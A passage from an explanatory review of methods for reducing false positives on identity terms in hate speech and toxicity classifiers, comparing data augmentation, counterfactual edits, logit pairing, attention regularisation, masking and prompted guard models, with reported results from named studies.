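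Markov and colleagues at OpenAI added 69,000 synthetic training examples to about 90,000 public ones. On real traffic, the area under the precision-recall curve for hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551. Adding 60,000 labelled texts from the company's own traffic then raised it to 0.843. These figures measure how well the model detected hate overall. The paper gives no false positive rates for identity terms before and after these additions.

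The published template pairs "Latino" with an insult and never with a compliment, so the training data includes harmless insults to objects but no harmless sentences about Latino people. Markov and colleagues acknowledge that the templates did not remove the bias, and that "gay" could still raise the hate score and "her" the sexual content score.

Adding test sentences to the training data can create new cues. A model trained partly on sentences from the HateCheck test set wrongly flagged "all immigrants", possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples containing that phrase were hateful. Those examples came from HateCheck, so it was no longer an independent test of that model.

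#### Minimal edits that change the label

Counterfactually augmented data consists of existing posts that people have edited as little as possible to reverse the label. An editor could make "I hate women" harmless by writing "I hate Mondays" or "I don't hate women". Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, trained classifiers with and without such edits. They tested them on HateCheck and on tweets containing identity or gender words:

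| Task and test set | Model | Harmless texts flagged, without / with edits | Hateful or sexist texts missed, without / with edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, tweets | BERT | 36% / 43% | 44% / 24% |
| Hate speech, tweets | logistic regression | 12% / 31% | 93% / 53% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | BERT | 24% / 8% | 35% / 13% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | logistic regression | 45% / 50% | 47% / 28% |
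| Sexism, tweets | BERT | 16% / 37% | 64% / 33% |
| Sexism, tweets | logistic regression | 19% / 29% | 71% / 56% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | BERT | 32% / 49% | 57% / 41% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | logistic regression | 32% / 60% | 65% / 32% |

Every classifier missed less abuse, but false positives rose in seven of the eight comparisons. Editing the group's name may explain much of the increase. "I hate women", labelled hateful, and "I hate Mondays", labelled not hateful, differ only in the last word, so a model trained on both learns to rely more on "women". On HateCheck, BERT models trained only on edits to identity or gender words had the highest false positive rates.

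The exception in the table supports this explanation. About 55% of the edits in the hate speech data changed emotional words instead, and the BERT model trained on them correctly labeled sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims" as not hateful. Sen and colleagues recommend mixing several kinds of edit.

#### Filtering and relabelling

Zhou and colleagues tested whether automatic methods could remove the influence of cues in the Founta tweets. One method keeps only a third of the training tweets, chosen by how confident a model was in the correct label during training. The "hard" third contains the tweets on which the model's confidence stayed low, and the "easy" third contains those on which it stayed high.

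Another method trains two models together. The simple model receives only the number of trigger words in a tweet, and the full model receives the whole tweet. Training combines their predictions, so the full model reduces the combined error most by learning what the trigger words cannot explain. The developer then discards the simple model.

| Training | Accuracy | Harmless identity mentions flagged | F1, tweets with identity mentions | Harmless swearing flagged | F1, tweets with swearing |
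|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2% | 10.2% | 89.8 | 64.7% | 97.3 |
| Random third | 94.1% | 9.3% | 89.5 | 67.2% | 97.4 |
| Hard third | 94.5% | 6.3% | 89.5 | 62.0% | 97.4 |
| Easy third | 94.0% | 5.9% | 86.8 | 60.3% | 97.2 |
| Two models, swear words | 89.7% | 14.0% | 87.0 | 43.7% | 87.9 |
| Two models, all trigger words | 90.4% | 11.2% | 85.5 | 44.6% | 90.4 |

Training against a simple model greatly reduced false positives on swearing, but F1 on those tweets also fell, so the model must have missed more toxic tweets. The method did not help with identity terms. Zhou and colleagues could not build a useful simple model from identity words alone because these occurred in only 4.4% of the training tweets.

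Training on the hard third gave the best balance for identity terms, with about four fewer false positives per 100 harmless mentions and almost the same F1. Training on the easy third gave slightly fewer false positives, although identity words are more strongly associated with toxicity in that third than in the full dataset. A weaker association in the data therefore does not guarantee a less biased model.

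None of these methods corrects wrong labels, so Zhou and colleagues also tried relabelling. They took tweets in African American English that were labelled toxic and had GPT-3 rewrite them in white-aligned English. If a classifier classified the new version as harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels, and in a sample of 50 the researchers agreed with 84% of the changes.

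Relabelling reduced the false positive rate for tweets in African American English from 16.8% to 12.7%, while overall F1 fell from 92.3 to 91.6. Training on the hard third gave a slightly higher false positive rate of 13.7% and an F1 of 92.6. On tweets by people who had reported their race, relabelling reduced the gap in flagging rates between African American and white authors from 5.4 to 3.7 percentage points, while training on the hard third barely changed it.

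Zhou and colleagues warn against using GPT-3's translations in practice. The method also does not transfer to identity terms. A tweet should keep its label when translated into another dialect, but replacing "gay" with "straight" can change the tweet's meaning.

### Changing the training objective

#### Penalising different scores for different groups

Counterfactual logit pairing adds a penalty whenever a classifier reacts differently to two versions of a comment that name different groups. Garg and colleagues define the total error as:

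loss = Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ average over x′ of | g(x) − g(x′) |

J is the usual error for a comment x with label y, x′ is the same comment with a different identity term, and g is the output before conversion to a score, like z in the linear model. λ sets the strength of the penalty. The original classifier scored "Some people are gay" at 0.98 and "Some people are straight" at 0.02, which correspond to z values of about 3.9 and −3.9. With λ at 1, the penalty for this pair is about 7.8, twice the usual error for giving a harmless comment a score of 0.98.

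Garg and colleagues compared logit pairing with masking, which replaces every listed identity term with the same marker, and with augmentation, which adds copies of training comments with the group changed and the label kept. These are the scores for "Some people are" followed by each of five words:

| Method | gay | straight | Jewish | Muslim | Christian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
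| Masking | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| Augmentation | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

On real harmless comments, logit pairing reduced the average counterfactual gap from 0.140 to 0.002, while augmentation reduced it only to 0.127. Logit pairing helped much less with terms left out of training, such as "Christian", where the gap fell only from 0.091 to 0.076, so groups that a developer forgets to include get little protection.

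AUC stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 for all methods. At a threshold of 0.5, however, the methods that reduced the gap flagged fewer harmless comments about groups and missed more toxic ones. Logit pairing with λ at 5 missed 83 toxic comments that the original model caught, and caught 20 that the original missed. One of the researchers judged that in 27 of the 83, changing the group would change whether the comment was toxic. "That's so gay" is an example.

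Applying the penalty only to harmless comments did not solve this. The network came to represent all identity terms in nearly the same way, so it also treated them alike in toxic comments, where the gap fell from 0.241 to 0.029. *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (2021) identifies sentences that become less likely when the group changes, such as "Women. lie. about. rape." A developer could exclude these from the penalty, because the stereotype is about one group.

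Google's machine learning library, TensorFlow, includes a ready-made tool for logit pairing. Its tutorial compares comments with and without gendered words and counts how often the flag changes. With logit pairing, the rate fell from about 13% to 1.3% for comments about women and from 14% to 1.4% for comments about men. The tutorial does not report how much more toxicity the model missed. It warns developers to leave slurs off the list, since a sentence with a slur should score higher for toxicity than the same sentence without it.

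#### Penalising the importance of a word

Kennedy and colleagues penalise the importance of group names directly, which avoids choosing a replacement for each one:

loss = usual error + α Σ φ(w)²

The sum covers every listed group name w in the text, φ is the importance Sampling and Occlusion assigns to w, and α sets the strength of the penalty. An importance of 2 or −2 adds 4α to the error, so training pushes the word's own effect towards zero. The model can still learn from the words around it.

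They compared this penalty with deleting the words, using the Gab posts and New York Times articles described earlier:

| Method | Hateful Gab posts missed | Gab flags that were correct | News articles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 33% | 70% | 22% |
| Group names deleted | 40% | 68% | 10% |
| Penalty, α = 0.1 | 31% | 70% | 17% |
| Penalty, α = 1 | 31% | 64% | 10% |

The strong penalty reduced false positives on news articles as much as deletion did, without missing more hate. The difference in missed hate between the penalty and ordinary BERT could be due to chance, because ordinary BERT's rate of missed hate varied by about seven percentage points between runs.

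But the strong penalty also made flags less reliable on Gab. By these figures, false positives there rose from roughly 107 to 143 among 1,214 harmless posts, an increase that testing on news articles alone would have missed. The penalised model relied more on words such as "poisoned" and "blamed", which are rarer in neutral news about a group but may be common in ordinary arguments on Gab.

#### Spreading attention over the sentence

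Pairing and importance penalties need a list of words. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, instead penalise any word whose representation draws on too little of its context.

BERT builds a new representation of each word in every layer by mixing information from all the words in the text. The attention weight aᵢⱼ is the share that word i takes from word j. Entropy measures how evenly the shares are spread:

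Hᵢ = − Σ aᵢⱼ log aᵢⱼ

If a word in a four-word text takes 97% from itself and 1% from each of the others, its entropy is 0.17. If it takes 25% from each, its entropy is 1.39. (Attanasio and colleagues first smooth the weights, which would change these values to 1.28 and 1.39.) They average the entropy over the words in each layer and subtract the total from the error:

loss = usual error − α Σ over layers of average H

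Attention regularisation rewards the model during training for using more context for every word, including cues that nobody has listed. On an English dataset of misogynistic tweets, it raised the average BPSN AUC on template sentences from 0.67 to 0.75. Kennedy and colleagues' penalty reached 0.77 with a full list of terms, but only 0.67 when the list omitted "woman" and "women". The penalty also lowered F1 on ordinary tweets from 69.6 to 57.4, while attention regularisation raised it to 70.9.

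The average BPSN AUC cannot show whether false positives fell in this test. When every term appears in the same templates, BPSN AUC and BNSP AUC are identical once averaged over all terms, because both compare every toxic sentence with every harmless sentence about another term. The published F1 scores imply that the share of harmless English templates flagged stayed at roughly 56%, while the share of misogynous ones missed fell from about 25% to 14%. These figures are approximate because they are derived from averages over several runs.

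The regularised model did worse on another dataset, where 88% of the training tweets were hateful. Judging by the F1 scores, it flagged about nine in ten harmless template sentences, far more than ordinary BERT did. BPSN AUC still rose from 0.67 to 0.71, so the ranking improved even though the default threshold was unusable. Attanasio and colleagues also report a 15% fall in the false negative rate, but they define false positives the wrong way round in the same passage, so the figure may refer to harmless texts.

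#### Learning groups and toxicity together

*Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, a survey, describes a method that trains a model to predict both whether a comment is toxic and which groups it mentions:

loss = Σ β [ α × toxicity error + (1 − α) × sum of group errors ]

The weight β is larger for harmless comments that mention a group, and α sets the balance between the two tasks. According to the survey, the method improved BPSN AUC on Civil Comments without increasing the bias towards missed toxicity. The method needs training comments labelled with the groups they mention, and few datasets provide these labels.

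### Changing the text or the score

#### Masking names and identity terms

Masking guarantees that a classifier gives the same score to two sentences that differ only in a masked word, but it can also raise the scores of harmless sentences. Of the five sentences in the table above, Garg and colleagues' original model wrongly flagged only the one about gay people at a threshold of 0.5. The masked model flagged four, including the one about straight people, because the marker that replaced the masked words took on the associations of all of them.

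A marker also removes information that a classifier sometimes needs. These invented examples show what different masks lose:

| Original | Masked text | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| I hate all women | I hate all | that the target is a group |
| White power | IDENTITY power | which movement uses the slogan |
| You sound like Hitler | You sound like PERSON | the insult |
| Go back to Africa | Go back to PLACE | the reference to ancestry |

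Replacing the identity term in the first example with a placeholder would give "I hate all IDENTITY", which keeps enough information to detect hate. Deleting the term loses that information, which may be why deletion made Kennedy and colleagues' classifier miss more hate. Masking does not stop a classifier from relying on related words that remain in the sentence, such as "mosque" after "Muslim" has been masked.

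*Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* describes a milder version that replaces a word with a more general one, such as "black" with "color". The survey warns that this can move the bias elsewhere. If "color" replaces "black" in every hateful post, a model can learn to treat "color" as a cue.

Masking can be more useful for account names than for group names. *An Effective, Robust and Fairness-aware Hate Speech Detection Framework* (2024) replaces every mention of an account with "MENTION", partly to avoid bias against a particular person. The placeholder still indicates that the post addresses someone. But names in the text itself, such as "Merkel", remain unchanged.

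Developers can also mask words during pretraining, before they train on labelled posts. At this stage, BERT learns to predict hidden words from their context. *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) found that always hiding words such as "gay" and "woman" during pretraining made the resulting hate speech classifiers more robust. The name of the group remains in the finished classifier's input, whereas masking that input would remove it.

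#### Averaging over substituted names

A customer who cannot retrain a moderation service could send it several versions of each text and average the scores:

averaged score = (1 / k) Σ f(text with name i)

Here k is the number of names. Averaging the original scores of Garg and colleagues' five sentences gives every group a score of 0.36. At a threshold of 0.5, the sentence about gay people would no longer be flagged, and the other four would remain unflagged. The customer has to send five queries instead of one.

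Averaging scores across groups loses the meaning of comments that apply to only one group. Suppose "Women lie about rape" scores 0.85, while the versions with "men", "students" and "nurses" score 0.40, 0.30 and 0.25. The average is 0.45, so a website with a threshold of 0.5 would miss the original. Averaging across politicians' names has the same problem, since "You sound like Hitler" would get the same score as "You sound like Gandhi".

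The result of averaging scores across names also depends on the list of names. Prabhakaran and colleagues tested a toxicity model on "I hate" followed by each of four musicians' names, and the scores ranged from 0.69 for Rihanna to 0.90. The average is 0.78, so at a threshold of 0.7, averaging would flag the sentence about Rihanna and leave the other three flagged.

No published study seems to have measured how averaging over names affects hate speech detection. The closest precedent that Garg and colleagues cite is a 2016 method by Landeiro and Culotta, which averages a text classifier's predictions over possible values of a hidden trait, such as the author's gender.

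### Guard models and prompted language models

Developers can adapt a large language model by training a small part of it, changing its instructions or showing it examples. Research from 2025 and 2026 has tested all three approaches, but apparently none of it compared false positives on neutral group names before and after the change, which is the most relevant measure here.

*PRIDE* (2025) used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model fixed. On a scale where 50 is neutral, the initial average bias scores for gender identity terms were 73 for Llama 3 8B, about 70 for Gemma 7B and 83 for Mistral 7B. About 25 hours of training, which changed less than 0.1% of each model's parameters, lowered the average scores by nearly 40 points. If all three scores fell by that much, Llama and Gemma ended well below 50, which would be a bias in the other direction.

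One method left the model unchanged and added ten learned artificial words to the prompt. It moved average scores by at most 9 points and worsened the scores for some terms. This suggests changing the model works better than changing the prompt, as it did with older classifiers. But the scores measure bias in the models' own language, not their decisions about other people's posts.

*Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025) found that the best prompting strategy for detection was to retrieve labelled examples for each text and include them in the prompt, although this made the system less efficient. Guard models such as Llama Guard 3 detected hateful and toxic text well but missed many stereotypes. The benchmark does not show whether the retrieved examples reduced false positives on identity terms. They could also cause new false positives if, for instance, most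 of the retrieved examples that mention Muslims are hateful.

Giving models written policies has had mixed results. Telling ShieldGemma that reclaimed slurs are allowed lowered its scores for reclaimed uses, but also for derogatory ones. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* found that Hy4 still missed more hate against women when given a definition of hate speech. Unlike logit pairing, a written policy does not directly penalise the model for treating two groups differently.

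Older remedies have not removed the problem from classifiers that people still use. Detoxify has a version called "Unbiased", yet Becker and colleagues report that all but one of the detectors they tested flagged many harmless texts about gay people. Their counts are doubtful, however. For prompted models, a developer could combine LoRA with logit pairing, since both work by training the model. Customers of a closed moderation service cannot train the model, so they can only change their thresholds or the text they send.
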